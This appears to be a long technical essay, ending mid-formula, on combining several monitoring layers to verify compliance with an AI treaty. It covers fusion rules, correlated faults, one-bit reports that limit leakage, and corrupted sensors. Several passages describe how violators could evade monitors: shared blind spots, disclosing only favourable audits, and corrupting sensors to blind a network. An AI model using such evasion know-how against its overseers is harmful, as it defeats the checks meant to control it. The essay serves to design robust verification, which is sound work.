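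Later work has also reduced the computation that fusion requires. Zeng and colleagues studied a fusion centre that makes repeated decisions and stores only the previous one, which it uses to choose between two precalculated fusion thresholds for the next. With n sensors, this reduces the work at each stage from the order of 4ⁿ steps to the order of n, and the detection probability converges to that of the optimal method. However, the method takes the sensors' error rates as given, so it does not solve the problem of setting their thresholds.

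Letting sensors communicate can also help them detect more violations at the same false alarm probability. *Interactive Distributed Detection* (Akofor and Chen, 2013) analyses a two-sensor system in which the sensor that makes the final decision first sends one bit to the other, which then uses that bit in its own report. This can improve detection for a fixed amount of data, but the advantage disappears in the long-run error rate as the sensors collect more data.

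### Agencies that set thresholds alone

In a treaty regime, different organisations may run the layers. Sandell lists compartmentalisation among the reasons real surveillance systems never bring all their information together, and an intelligence agency might not tell the others how sensitive its methods are. Each organisation would then choose a threshold that made sense for its own layer.

The consequences can be severe. Suppose, as in the power meter example, that one check in a hundred involves a violation and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false accusation. The best threshold for a layer on its own is then 1.79. The table compares six such agencies with a regime that sets all the thresholds together. Losses are in units of one false accusation.

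| Arrangement | Threshold | False alarm probability | Detection probability | Expected cost per 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | – | 0% | 0% | 200 |
| One layer | 1.79 | 3.7% | 54% | 128 |
| Six layers set separately, OR | 1.79 | 20% | 99% | 200 |
| Six layers set jointly, OR | 2.56 | 3.1% | 83% | 65 |
| Six layers set separately, 2-of-6 | 1.79 | 1.8% | 93% | 33 |
| Six layers set jointly, 4-of-6 | 0.95 | 1.0% | 93% | 23 |

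Under the OR rule, six agencies that each choose a sensible sensitivity on their own produce a regime no better than no monitoring, because the false accusations cancel out the benefit of catching almost every violation. More generally, Tsitsiklis showed that if every sensor reports whichever hypothesis better explains its own reading, the error rate can fall toward zero arbitrarily more slowly as the network grows than it would if all sensors used the best common rule.

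Letting the agencies react to one another does not necessarily solve the problem. If all six start at 1.79 under OR and each chooses the best response to the others' current thresholds, they all become far too strict. In the next round they all become too lenient, and they keep alternating instead of settling at 2.56. To settle there, they would need to take turns or let one body set all the thresholds.

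Choosing the right fusion rule achieves most of the possible reduction in cost. Switching from OR to 2-of-6 lowers the cost from 200 to 33 without any agency changing its threshold, while full joint design lowers it only a little further, to 23. The joint thresholds don't need to be exact, since moving all six by 0.1 in either direction from 0.95 raises the cost only to about 25.

A joint design requires the agencies to keep to it. At a threshold of 0.95, each layer gives false alarms in 17% of checks on complying parties, and an agency that outsiders judge by its own record would be tempted to raise its threshold. If all six layers returned to a threshold of 1.79 while the regime still used the 4-of-6 rule, the detection probability would fall from 93% to 43%.

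## What happens when layers alarm or fail together?

Most of the figures so far assume that the six layers make their errors independently. If one fault can trigger several layers at once, the aggregate false alarm rate may be a hundred times higher than in those figures, even if every layer's own error rates are correct. If one trick can evade several layers, the OR rule can miss many more violations than expected.

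### Dependence given compliance and given violation

Layers are positively dependent given compliance if their false alarms coincide more often than they would by chance, and positively dependent given violation if they tend to catch and miss the same violations. These two kinds of dependence can have different causes. A power surge might trigger two monitors at a compliant site, but this does not help predict whether both would miss a well-hidden training run. Pooling checks from compliant and violating cases would not measure either kind, because any two working layers tend to alarm together when there is a violation and so look correlated even if their errors are independent.

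For two layers with false alarm probabilities p₁ and p₂, a covariance c expresses the dependence:

AND false alarm probability = p₁p₂ + c

OR false alarm probability = p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂ − c

The same formulas, with a separate covariance, give the detection probabilities. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs* applies them to tests for a disease of sheep. Positive dependence lowers both the false alarm and the detection probability under OR and raises both under AND, a contrast that Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) point out for medical tests in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*.

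Suppose alarms from two layers in the running example have a correlation of 0.2, whether the state is complying or violating. Compared with independent layers, false alarms under OR fall from 9.8% to 8.8%, and detections fall from 84% to 79%. Under AND, detections rise from 36% to 41%, but false alarms rise nearly fivefold, from 0.25% to 1.2%, because independent layers so rarely give false alarms together.

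### A shared fault and a shared blind spot

Suppose one fault triggers all six layers in 1% of compliant checks. To keep each layer's overall false alarm probability at 5%, its rate in the other 99% of checks must be (0.05 − 0.01) ÷ 0.99, or 4.04%. The OR rule then gives a false alarm with probability 0.01 + 0.99 × (1 − 0.9596⁶), or 22.7%.

Suppose also that 10% of violations use a method that none of the six layers can detect. Each layer must then catch two-thirds of the remaining violations to keep its overall detection probability at 60%.

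| Rule | False alarms, independent | False alarms, shared fault | Detection, independent | Detection, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 26.5% | 22.7% | 99.6% | 89.9% |
| 2-of-6 | 3.3% | 3.2% | 95.9% | 88.4% |
| 3-of-6 | 0.22% | 1.1% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| 4-of-6 | 0.009% | 1.0% | 54.4% | 61.2% |
| 5-of-6 | 0.0002% | 1.0% | 23.3% | 31.6% |
| AND | 0.000002% | 1.0% | 4.7% | 7.9% |

The fault produces a correlation of only 0.19 between any two layers' false alarms, yet it multiplies the false alarm probability of the 4-of-6 rule by more than 100. Over 24,000 checks of compliant sites, that rule would produce about 241 false accusations instead of 2. If one check in 1,000 involves a violation, the chance that a 4-of-6 finding is correct falls from 86% to 5%. Raising k cannot fix this, because no k-of-n rule can have a false alarm probability below the probability of the fault.

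Under the OR rule, layers that fail together miss more violations. The share missed rises from 0.4% to 10%, and adding layers with the same blind spot would hardly reduce it. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains why in medical terms, showing that when two tests are positively dependent, the second catches a smaller share of the cases that the first missed. In this example, a layer that catches 60% of all violations catches only 2.4% of those that the other five miss.

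Dependence between layers can raise or lower the false alarm probability of the middle rules, such as 2-of-6. The average stays at 0.3 false alarms per compliant check, but the alarms are concentrated in fewer checks. The effect on a k-of-n rule depends on how many layers each cause affects. The fault above slightly lowers the false alarm probability of 2-of-6, while a fault that always triggered exactly two layers would raise it.

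### Bounds that hold whatever the dependence

The layers' individual error rates limit the aggregate error rates, even if we don't know how the layers depend on one another. A compliant check produces 0.3 false alarms on average, and a 3-of-6 finding requires at least three alarms, so at most 0.3 ÷ 3, or 10%, of compliant checks can end in a false finding. The rate would reach that limit if every false alarm came from a fault that triggered exactly three layers. Similarly, an average of 2.4 layers stay silent during a violation, and the 3-of-6 rule misses a violation only when at least four are silent, so it misses at most 2.4 ÷ 4, or 60%, of violations.

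Salako (2025), in *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds*, proves the best possible bounds of this kind, including for layers with unequal rates. For n layers with the same probability p of alarming, the probability of at least k alarms lies between

max(0, 1 − n(1 − p) ÷ (n − k + 1)) and min(1, np ÷ k).

| Rule | False alarm probability | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| OR | 5–30% | 60–100% |
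| 2-of-6 | 0–15% | 52–100% |
| 3-of-6 | 0–10% | 40–100% |
| 4-of-6 | 0–7.5% | 20–90% |
| 5-of-6 | 0–6% | 0–72% |
| AND | 0–5% | 0–60% |

Only OR has a worst-case false alarm probability close to its value under independence.

A regime could use these bounds to guarantee a false alarm limit. *Multiple testing under negative dependence* (2022) describes Rüger's method, which keeps the false alarm rate of a k-of-n rule within a limit α, however the layers depend on each other, by holding each layer's rate to kα/n. For a 1% limit under 3-of-6, each layer may give false alarms in at most 0.5% of checks. If every layer had the power meter's ROC curve and the misses were independent, the regime would detect 17% of violations. If designers could also rely on false alarms being independent, they could allow each layer a rate of about 8.5% and detect 93%. A limit of 7.9% per layer would be safe even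 without full independence, as long as no group of layers gives false alarms together more often than independent layers would.

Records of how often pairs of layers alarm together would lower the guaranteed limit on false alarms. *Improved Bounds on the Probability of a Union* (2025) derives tighter bounds from such joint probabilities. For example, suppose each of the 15 pairs raises false alarms together in at most 0.3% of checks. Three simultaneous alarms contain three pairs, so the false alarm probability of the 3-of-6 rule is at most 15 × 0.3% ÷ 3, or 1.5%, instead of 10%.

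### The best rule when the dependence is known

If the dependence between layers is known, the fusion rule can account for it. Drakopoulos and Lee (1991), in *Optimum multisensor fusion of correlated local decisions*, derived the best rule for correlated reports under the Neyman-Pearson criterion. The rule still compares the likelihood ratio of the whole pattern of reports with a threshold, but the ratio is no longer a product of one factor per layer. Kam, Zhu and Gray (1992), in *Optimal data fusion of correlated local decisions in multiple sensor detection systems*, wrote the rule in terms of correlations among pairs, triples and larger groups of sensors. If all these correlations are zero, the rule reduces to the Chair-Varshney rule. Otherwise the weighted sum contains extra terms for combinations of alarms, so two alarms together may count for more or less than the sum of their separate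 weights.

In the shared-fault example, if detections remain independent, six alarms have a likelihood ratio of 4.7, compared with 3 million if false alarms were also independent. Six alarms are therefore weaker evidence than exactly two (6.7) and far weaker than exactly five (about 300,000). A rule that finds a violation after three, four or five alarms, but not six, has a false alarm probability of 0.12% and detects 77% of violations. The ordinary 3-of-6 rule detects 82%, but its false alarm probability is nine times as high. A government would struggle to defend ignoring six alarms, so a more practical response is to look for a common fault before making an accusation.

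Even two sensors can require unusual rules when their noise is correlated. Willett, Swaszek and Blum (2000), in *The good, bad, and ugly*, studied this case for bell-curve noise and considered it arguably the simplest meaningful problem of its kind. In some cases the best design gives each sensor a single threshold, but in others it ignores one sensor or gives it two thresholds. Sometimes the best fusion rule is XOR, which declares a violation when exactly one sensor alarms. Willett and Swaszek, in *Optimal quantization in the dependent Gaussian problem*, report that even under AND and OR, single thresholds are provably optimal only for some combinations of signal and correlation.

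XOR can outperform AND when a shared fault causes most false alarms. In one example, two layers each give false alarms in 5% of checks, but a shared fault makes them do so together in 4.5% of checks, leaving 0.5% for each alone. If each layer independently detects 60% of violations, two alarms have a likelihood ratio of 8 and a lone alarm has a ratio of 48. XOR then detects 48% of violations with a 1% false alarm probability, while AND detects 36% with a 4.5% false alarm probability.

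Drakopoulos and Lee also found that, in a model with one correlation parameter, stronger correlation reduced both the system's performance and the benefit of adding detectors. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) cites a formula for this loss for meter readings with normally distributed errors. If the readings have correlation ρ, k of them are worth k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, six readings are worth three independent ones, and no number of readings can be worth more than five.

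### How much data the estimates need

If six layers are conditionally independent, the fusion centre needs two error rates for each, or 12 numbers. Otherwise, it needs the probability of each of the 64 possible alarm patterns under compliance and again under violation. Each set of 64 probabilities must add up to 1, so 63 of them determine the last, and the two sets together require 126 numbers.

Ten years of checks would provide enough data to estimate some of the probabilities under compliance. If the layers are independent, any given pair would give joint false alarms about 60 times in 24,000 checks, but any given three would do so only about three times. The probabilities for violations are much harder to estimate. If one check in 1,000 involves a violation, the same ten years would produce only 24 examples from which to estimate 63 probabilities.

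Inspectors would often not know which checks those were, either. Medical researchers face this problem when they have no perfect test to compare with. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* counts seven unknowns for two dependent tests, but the test results supply only three independent figures, so the analyst needs outside information. The same count for six layers gives 127 unknowns and 63 independent figures. The analyst could assume a simple structure, such as a single shared fault, but the answer would then depend on that assumption.

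#### Copulas and learned methods

One way to build such a structure is with a copula, a function that describes how several quantities vary together, separately from how each varies alone. *Copula-based fusion of correlated decisions* derives a fusion rule that starts from each sensor's own distribution, without prior knowledge of the joint distribution. *Distributed detection of a nuclear radioactive source using fusion of correlated decisions* applies the approach to a few radiation counters and reports better detection than with the Chair-Varshney rule. *Distributed Sequential Hypothesis Testing with Dependent Sensor Observations* (2019) extends the approach to sequential tests.

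Zhang, Theagarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Fusion of Correlated Decisions Using Regular Vine Copulas*, build the joint distribution from a chain of two-variable copulas. In their simulations with three sensors, this method clearly beat the Chair-Varshney rule, which did worse than random guessing when the dependence was strong. With strongly correlated noise, however, the copula method was only slightly better than guessing. It also needs plenty of data. The fusion centre needs the raw readings to learn the dependence, which must then stay the same. An intelligence agency might refuse to share its readings, and a new generation of chips could change the dependence.

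Neural networks can learn the dependence between sensors without an explicit model. *DIFNet* (2025) does so for sensors whose noise is correlated in unknown ways. Its sensors exchange learned parameters instead of raw measurements. But Abdelkader and colleagues list calibration, missing reports and changing conditions among the open problems for learned fusion.

An inspectorate might instead ask a language model to combine the layers' reports. Shao and colleagues tested four models on simulated cases in which two sources each sent three reports. Three agreeing reports from one source should have counted as 3 independent reports if their errors were uncorrelated, 1.7 if the correlation was 0.3, and 1 if they were copies. A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once. Given this instruction, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in all 744 cases with uncorrelated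 errors, and their estimates moved further from the correct probabilities. Counting related layers as one would similarly discard evidence unless their reports were exact copies.

### Are the six AI layers independent?

Baker and colleagues call their six layers "largely independent", but the requirements they describe for each layer suggest several ways for layers to fail together. The table combines those requirements with plausible examples.

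| Shared element | Layers affected | How they could alarm together | How they could miss together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's declaration of its work | On-chip features, network taps, analog sensors | An innocent mistake in the declaration conflicts with all three | A false declaration is consistent enough to pass all three |
| Analysis software and the trusted computers that run it | Network taps, analog sensors | A software bug flags honest work | A flaw in the software hides the same violation from both |
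| Chip suppliers | On-chip features, and any taps or sensors that use the same supplier's chips | A faulty update corrupts their records | A hidden backdoor lets the violator alter them |
| The site's staff | Whistleblowers, interviews, human intelligence sources | One false rumour reaches all three | A small, loyal team keeps the secret |

The two sensors on the Vela satellite had a similar weakness. Baker and colleagues propose different mechanisms for each layer, which should remove some shared causes, but the layers would still check the same declarations and depend on many of the same people.

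A fusion rule can allow for these groups without estimating 126 probabilities. Suppose mistaken declarations trigger all three technical layers in 1% of compliant checks, and the layers are otherwise independent. The 3-of-6 rule then has a false alarm probability of 1.2%. If the rule also requires at least one alarm from a human layer and one from a technical layer, this drops to 0.29%, while detection falls only from 82% to 79%.

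#### Testing for independence

Inspectors can look for shared causes of false alarms by seeing whether layers alarm together more often than their separate rates predict. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* uses this comparison for medical tests. In a year of 2,400 checks at sites known to be compliant, two independent layers should alarm together about six times. The 1% fault that triggers all six layers would raise that to about 28, enough for inspectors to detect the fault from a year's records.

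Rarer faults could escape notice for much longer. A fault that set off all six layers in one of every 10,000 checks would still more than double the false alarm probability of 4-of-6, from 0.009% to 0.019%. To be 95% confident that such faults are rarer than that, inspectors would need about 30,000 checks in which the six layers never all alarmed together, or more than 12 years of monthly checks at 200 sites. If all six did alarm together even once at a compliant site, that would be strong evidence against independence, because independent layers would do so only once in 64 million checks.

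To study shared misses, inspectors would need to stage violations and record which layers failed together. With about 30 staged violations, there would be a 96% chance that at least one escaped all six layers, through the 10% blind spot or otherwise. If the layers were independent, that chance would be only 12%. But staged violations include only the tricks that testers think of, and a real violator who found a shared blind spot would use it every time. The 10% in the example could then become 100%, and no fusion rule would detect the violations.

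Inspectors therefore also need evidence about how the layers work. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* argues that medical tests can be assumed independent only if they are based on different biology. For AI monitoring, the equivalent would be layers measuring different physical or human traces of a violation, with hardware from separate suppliers and analysis software from separate teams. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes and red teaming, in which friendly experts try to defeat the system. Those experts would need to attack all six layers at once, because testing one layer at a time cannot reveal a shared blind spot.

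## How much is lost when a layer reports only pass or fail?

A power meter produces a number, but the fusion centre in the running example receives only whether it raised an alarm, which discards much of the evidence. At a false alarm probability of 0.22% per check, counting alarms under the 3-of-6 rule detects 82% of violations, while adding up the layers' full scores would detect about 96%. Proposals for verifying AI agreements still favour yes-or-no answers because each further bit that leaves a data centre could reveal secret information.

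### Why AI proposals favour one-bit answers

In the scheme of Baker and colleagues, a state may have to let inspectors run tests on its AI models, data and code without seeing the tests first, since knowing them would make cheating easier. The state can protect its secrets by confirming that each test outputs very little, such as "pass" or "fail". Baker and colleagues treat this as the minimum and suggest increasing the output if a finding is ambiguous. They warn that even kilobytes could reveal algorithms or small amounts of training data, though full model weights or datasets might take terabytes.

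Monthly reports from six layers stay well below that. At one bit per layer, they add up to 720 bits, or 90 bytes, per site over ten years. At three bits per layer, they add up to 270 bytes. However, some secrets, such as a 256-bit encryption key, would fit into 90 bytes. Automated monitoring could also produce far more answers. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects inspectors' software to screen millions of computing jobs a day. One bit for each of a million jobs is 125 kilobytes a day, so a leakage limit needs to cover all outputs over time.

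Cankaya thinks that even a few bits could matter, because the computers that evaluate the evidence would include programmable devices under the verifier's control. A malicious device could use one bit to leak the answer to the yes-or-no question its owner cares about most. It could even send that bit by failing. If results are released only when several computers agree, a device programmed to disagree would block the result, and its owner would notice. Cankaya therefore proposes that the parties agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate before investigating.

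Honest answers can reveal secrets too. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that a series of narrow compliance reports may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially when combined with satellite images and data on hiring and power use. A rival could also store the reports and analyse them later with better tools.

### Information barriers for nuclear warheads

Radiation measurements can help nuclear inspectors confirm that an object is a warhead, but they can also reveal its design. An information barrier is a sealed system that takes the measurement, analyses it and shows inspectors only the conclusion. Cankaya describes two examples. CIVET runs jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect, and releases only a go or no-go result. TRIS uses custom hardware to perform one specific analysis on a compressed radiation spectrum.

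AI verification would be harder to seal off in this way. Inspectors can use a warhead measurement to answer the same narrow question every time, so simple electronics are enough. The rules for AI may change, and checking compliance may require inspectors to repeat part of a computation. That takes powerful, programmable computers, which have many more places to hide a flaw. According to Cankaya, three decades of nuclear research have not produced electronics that both sides trust, apart from very simple chips.

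Cankaya's design uses at least three separate computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, instead of a mutually trusted chip. The computers examine the same evidence inside the data centre, and a result leaves only if they agree. The operator keeps the underlying records, and the verifier holds cryptographic fingerprints of them that would expose any later change. A pass-or-fail output therefore hides the detail without destroying it, and inspectors can have old records examined again with new software.

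### What a threshold discards

In the running example, a layer alarms when its score exceeds 1.64. A score of 1.7 has a likelihood ratio of about 4 and a score of 4 has a ratio of about 330, but the fusion centre treats both as an alarm with a ratio of 12. Information is also lost when a layer doesn't alarm. If all six layers score 1.5, none of them alarms, and the combined likelihood ratio of the six passes is 0.006. The combined ratio of the scores themselves is about 530, which is strong evidence of a violation. Conversely, three scores of 1.7 and three of −1 produce a finding under 3-of-6, although the scores are about 900 times more probable if the party is complying.

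The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures this loss. It is the average, over readings from a complying party, of

log(probability of the reading under compliance ÷ probability under violation).

A threshold merges many readings into one report and gives them all the same pooled likelihood ratio. Merging cannot increase the divergence between the two hypotheses, and it leaves the divergence unchanged only if the merged readings already had the same ratio. This is a case of the data processing inequality, under which no processing of the evidence can make the two hypotheses easier to tell apart.

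For scores that shift by 1.9 standard deviations, the divergence is 1.9²/2, or about 1.8. Reporting only pass or fail at a threshold of 1.64 reduces it to 0.70. The best threshold for a very large network, about 0.4, keeps 1.15, or 64%. *Distributed Detection in Ad Hoc Networks Through Quantized Consensus* (2016) explains that, with a fixed limit on false alarms, the probability of a miss shrinks exponentially as observations accumulate, at a rate equal to the divergence of whatever the sensors send. At the best threshold, a large network of one-bit sensors therefore needs about 1.6 times as many sensors to match one that sends full readings.

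### How much two or three bits recover

Six layers are few enough to calculate the loss directly. The sum of the six scores averages 0 for a complying party and 11.4 for a cheating one, with a standard deviation of √6, or 2.45. A threshold of about 6.97 gives a false alarm probability of 0.22% and detects 96.5% of violations.

Between these extremes, a layer can report which band its score falls in. Two bits are enough for four bands. With cut-offs at 0.13, 1.13 and 2.13, the bands are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 points, and the regime finds a violation if the six layers total at least 10 points. Three bits are enough for eight bands, which here have cut-offs 0.6 apart and are worth 0 to 7 points. Every rule in the table has a false alarm probability of about 0.22%.

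| Report from each layer | Rule | Violations detected | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bit, threshold 1.64 | 3 of 6 alarms | 82% | 18% |
| One bit, threshold 1.20 | 4 of 6 alarms | 84% | 16% |
| Two bits | 10 of 18 points | 94% | 6% |
| Three bits | 23 of 42 points | 96% | 4% |
| Full score | Sum above 6.97 | 96.5% | 3.5% |

Adding a second bit to a layer's pass/fail report recovers more than four-fifths of the loss, and a third bit recovers most of the rest. Choosing a better threshold for one-bit reports helps much less.

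Coarse reports also limit the damage from a faulty instrument. If a broken meter reads 7 and the other five layers read 0, the full-score rule produces a finding of violation from the meter alone. Under the two-bit rule no layer can contribute more than 3 points, so a finding always needs evidence from at least four layers. To use full scores, the regime must also know how often a complying site produces extreme readings. An official could plausibly sort interviews and whistleblower reports into four grades, even though they do not produce scores with a known bell curve.

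### When many one-bit sensors are better

Limited transmission capacity, rather than secrecy, gives engineers who design wireless networks a reason to prefer one-bit reports. *Wireless Sensors in Distributed Detection Applications*, by Chamberland and Veeravalli, discusses networks whose sensors must share this capacity. They had shown in 2003 that, if the total number of bits is fixed, using many one-bit sensors is often better than getting detailed reports from fewer.

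A detailed report uses at least two bits and, by the divergences above, provides at most 1.8. Two one-bit sensors would use two bits in total and provide 1.15 each, or 2.3 together. The same reasoning applies whenever one bit preserves at least half of a sensor's information. For example, twelve one-bit layers under a 7-of-12 rule would detect 99.3% of violations, compared with 94% for six two-bit layers at the same false alarm probability.

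The argument requires a large supply of extra sensors as good as the first ones and conditionally independent of them. A treaty does not have that supply, though it may well have a fixed budget of bits because of leakage. Baker and colleagues found six layers after a broad search, and several of those would share declarations, software or staff. With the number of layers fixed at six, the only way to use a larger budget is to send more bits per layer.

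### Combining scores before anything leaves

A regime can avoid much of the conflict between secrecy and detection by adding up the layers' scores first and applying a threshold only to the total. The system then releases one bit instead of six, and the regime still detects 96.5% of violations. Applying a threshold at each layer discards evidence that could have been interpreted alongside the other layers' scores.

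Cankaya's sealed computers could do this for the three technical layers. Baker and colleagues describe another option, Confidential Computing, in which several parties give encrypted data to one approved program on specific hardware. A digital signature then confirms that the result came from that program. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this method for confidential safety evaluations with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Confidential Computing is not yet secure enough to rely on against a hostile state. Baker and colleagues cite a report from the chipmaker Intel that 55 vulnerabilities were discovered in 2024 in its own and its rival AMD's Confidential Computing technologies.

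Cryptography can also combine scores that no single computer ever sees. In additive secret sharing, each layer splits its score into two random-looking parts:

1. Suppose two layers have scores of 17 and 12, and all sums start again from 0 on reaching 1,000.
2. The first layer sends 640 to computer A and 377 to computer B. These add up to 1,017, which counts as 17.
3. The second layer sends 205 to A and 807 to B, which add up to 1,012, or 12.
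4. A's total is 845 and B's is 184. Together they make 1,029, or 29, the sum of the two scores.

Neither computer learns anything about either score unless the two collude. A second protocol can compare the total with the threshold without revealing the total. An intelligence agency could contribute a score this way without naming a source, though it would still have to score its evidence honestly.

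An accused government would want to know which evidence counted against it, and a single fused bit would not show this. Inspectors also could not see which layers alarmed together, which is how they would discover a shared fault. The sealed system would need to keep each layer's results for later examination.

### Graded and staged disclosure

One bit is also too little for governments that start from different priors. In the earlier example, a suspicious government needed a likelihood ratio of 21 to be 90% sure of a violation, and a trusting one needed 891. A fused result with three grades, divided at those two values, would take only 1.6 bits and show each government whether the evidence met its own standard. In the running example, 81% of violations would reach the top grade and another 15% the middle one. A complying site would reach the top grade in fewer than one check in 10,000.

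The regime can instead have each layer report one bit, with a threshold of 0.95, and open the full scores only if at least three layers alarm. It then finds a violation if the sum of the scores exceeds 6.97. The false alarm probability can't exceed 0.22%, because every finding must still pass the full-score test. Only 1% of violations trigger fewer than three alarms, so the regime detects at least 95.5% of them. But it would also open the scores in 6.7% of checks on complying sites, or about 13 of 200 sites each month. A verifier that wanted those scores for espionage would have a motive to trigger false alarms, so this design needs a limit like Cankaya's fault budget.

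### What recent systems have demonstrated

In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) tested a system in which an AI auditor reads private files and answers a verifier's questions with only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer carries at most two bits, so a session of 40 questions leaks at most 80 bits. Rowstron argues that this makes it infeasible to extract a 256-bit key. The argument holds for one session, but four sessions could leak up to 320 bits.

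The test used public code for 21 computer science papers, and the system treated that code as private. When Rowstron gave the verifier the wrong paper, it correctly concluded in every case that the code did not implement the paper or produce its results. With the right papers, 5 of the 42 answers to the same two questions were not the expected "yes", though those 5 looked correct on inspection. The test only emulated the secure hardware, and the auditor sent data to an outside AI model.

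Three other questions, such as whether the code was complete or of production quality, did not depend on the paper, but 18 of their 63 answers (29%) still changed between the two runs. Rowstron describes this as less than 20% of answers, which is right only if the total includes the two questions about the paper. Most of the changes seemed to involve borderline cases, where a small difference in judgement reverses the answer. Rowstron suggests reporting probabilities when users need more detail.

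Zero-knowledge proofs go further by letting an operator prove a claim without revealing anything else about the hidden data. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) develops a formal model of AI oversight based on them, and Peigné, Nguyen and Wang argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026) that such proofs could replace self-reporting in rules on training. Computing time is still an obstacle. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one AI chip to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens (pieces of text) through a 13-billion-parameter model. A large data centre could spare the roughly 670 chip-hours needed for a sample of 3,000 such proofs, but frontier models are much bigger.

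Even a perfect proof reveals whether the claim is true. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026), on proving that a person wrote a text, derives the minimum that must leak. If honest and dishonest cases are equally likely, and a test passes every honest case and 5.8% of dishonest ones, each decision must reveal at least 0.81 bits. A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, so it is close to the minimum for a test that accurate.

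Daley mentions a method that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but cautions that these results do not show a whole regime could protect its secrets from a hostile state.

Minimal output can also make it easier to hide bad results. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a system that reveals only a verdict, the audit's public settings and digital fingerprints of the files. It acknowledges that a developer could run many audits and disclose only the favourable ones. If a violator had a 40% chance of passing each audit, and the results were independent, five attempts would give it a 92% chance of passing at least once. The verifier would need to know how many audits the developer had run, and reporting that number takes only a few more bits.

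## What if some sensors report falsely on purpose?

Both sides in a treaty dispute may gain from a false report. A cheating state wants the layers monitoring it to stay silent, while a government looking for a pretext wants an alarm. Engineers call a sensor that may send any report, true or false, a Byzantine sensor. Vempaty, Tong and Varshney (2013), in *Distributed Inference with Byzantine Data*, trace the name to a problem that Lamport and colleagues posed in 1982, in which the generals of a Byzantine army must agree on a battle plan by messenger even though some of them may be traitors.

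Much of the research is about radios that share licensed frequencies. Kallas describes greedy radios that report a free frequency as occupied to keep it for themselves, and malicious ones that may also hide a real transmission. Unlike sensors that share an innocent fault, a Byzantine sensor can choose the timing and direction of its errors to do the most harm.

### How many corrupted layers each rule withstands

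One corrupted layer can create a finding of violation under OR or suppress one under AND. A k-of-n rule withstands up to k − 1 corrupted layers that raise false alarms if no uncorrupted layer also raises one, and up to n − k that stay silent if every uncorrupted layer detects the violation. A designer who wants to withstand b corrupted layers of either kind needs both k − 1 and n − k to be at least b, which is possible only if b is less than half of n. With six layers, a regime can withstand at most two, using a 3-of-6 or 4-of-6 rule.

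Honest layers also make mistakes, so corruption does harm well before it reaches these limits. For the running example:

| Rule | False accusers withstood | Silenced layers withstood | False alarm probability with one false accuser | Detection probability with one silenced layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 5 | 100% | 99% |
| 2-of-6 | 1 | 4 | 23% | 91% |
| 3-of-6 | 2 | 3 | 2.3% | 68% |
| 4-of-6 | 3 | 2 | 0.12% | 34% |
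| 5-of-6 | 4 | 1 | 0.003% | 8% |
| AND | 5 | 0 | 0.00003% | 0% |

Under the 3-of-6 rule, two sensor layers that report falsely cannot produce a finding by themselves. But a single layer that always alarms raises the false alarm probability from 0.22% to 2.3%, or from 54 false findings to about 540 over 24,000 checks. Two such layers raise it to 19%, because then only one of the other four has to alarm by mistake. Unequal weights can make this worse if they give one layer enough votes to produce a finding alone, as any layer can under the OR rule.

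### The blinding threshold

A large network can become useless even when only some of its sensors are corrupt. Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, work out when this happens for identical, conditionally independent sensors with yes-or-no reports. The fusion centre doesn't know which sensors are corrupt, so it treats each one as corrupt with probability a.

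Suppose that every corrupted sensor inverts its report. The centre then receives an alarm from a given sensor with probability

- (1 − a)Pd + a(1 − Pd) if there is a violation, and
- (1 − a)Pf + a(1 − Pf) if there is none.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives (1 − 2a)(Pd − Pf). At a = 1/2 the difference is zero, so alarms are equally likely in both cases and the reports carry no information. No fusion rule can then do better than guessing from the prior.

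With the running example's error rates, the loss is already severe below one half:

| Share of sensors that invert | Alarm rate under compliance | Alarm rate under violation | Likelihood ratio of an alarm | Sensors needed to replace one in an honest network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 60% | 12 | 1 |
| 20% | 23% | 56% | 2.4 | 3 |
| 40% | 41% | 52% | 1.3 | 29 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 | No number is enough |

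The last column compares Kullback-Leibler divergences, so it applies to large networks. For instance, a hundred sensors, each with a 40% chance of being corrupted, detect about 69% of violations with a 4% false alarm probability under a rule that requires 50 alarms, while one honest sensor detects 60% with a 5% false alarm probability.

Corrupted sensors that do not always invert their reports are less effective. If a corrupted sensor turns silence into an alarm with probability s and an alarm into silence with probability t, the network goes blind when the corrupted fraction of sensors, a, equals 1/(s + t). A sensor that always alarms has s = 1 and t = 0, so such sensors cannot blind a network until they make up all of it. If more than half of the sensors are corrupt, constant inversion would help the centre, which could reverse its conclusions, so the attackers should lie less often. Attackers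 with 80% of the sensors would blind the network by inverting 62.5% of those sensors' reports. *Byzantine Attacks in RIS-Enhanced Cooperative Spectrum Sensing*, a 2025 paper on radio networks, still describes attackers by a, s and t.

### Why better-informed attackers need fewer sensors

The figure of one half assumes that corrupted sensors are as error-prone as honest ones. An attacker that misreads the situation and then inverts its reading sends a true report by accident. Rawat, Anand and colleagues (2011), in *Collaborative Spectrum Sensing in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks*, derived the general condition, which *Byzantine Attack and Defense in Cognitive Radio Networks* (2015) reproduces in a survey:

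blinding share = honest gap ÷ (honest gap + attackers' gap),

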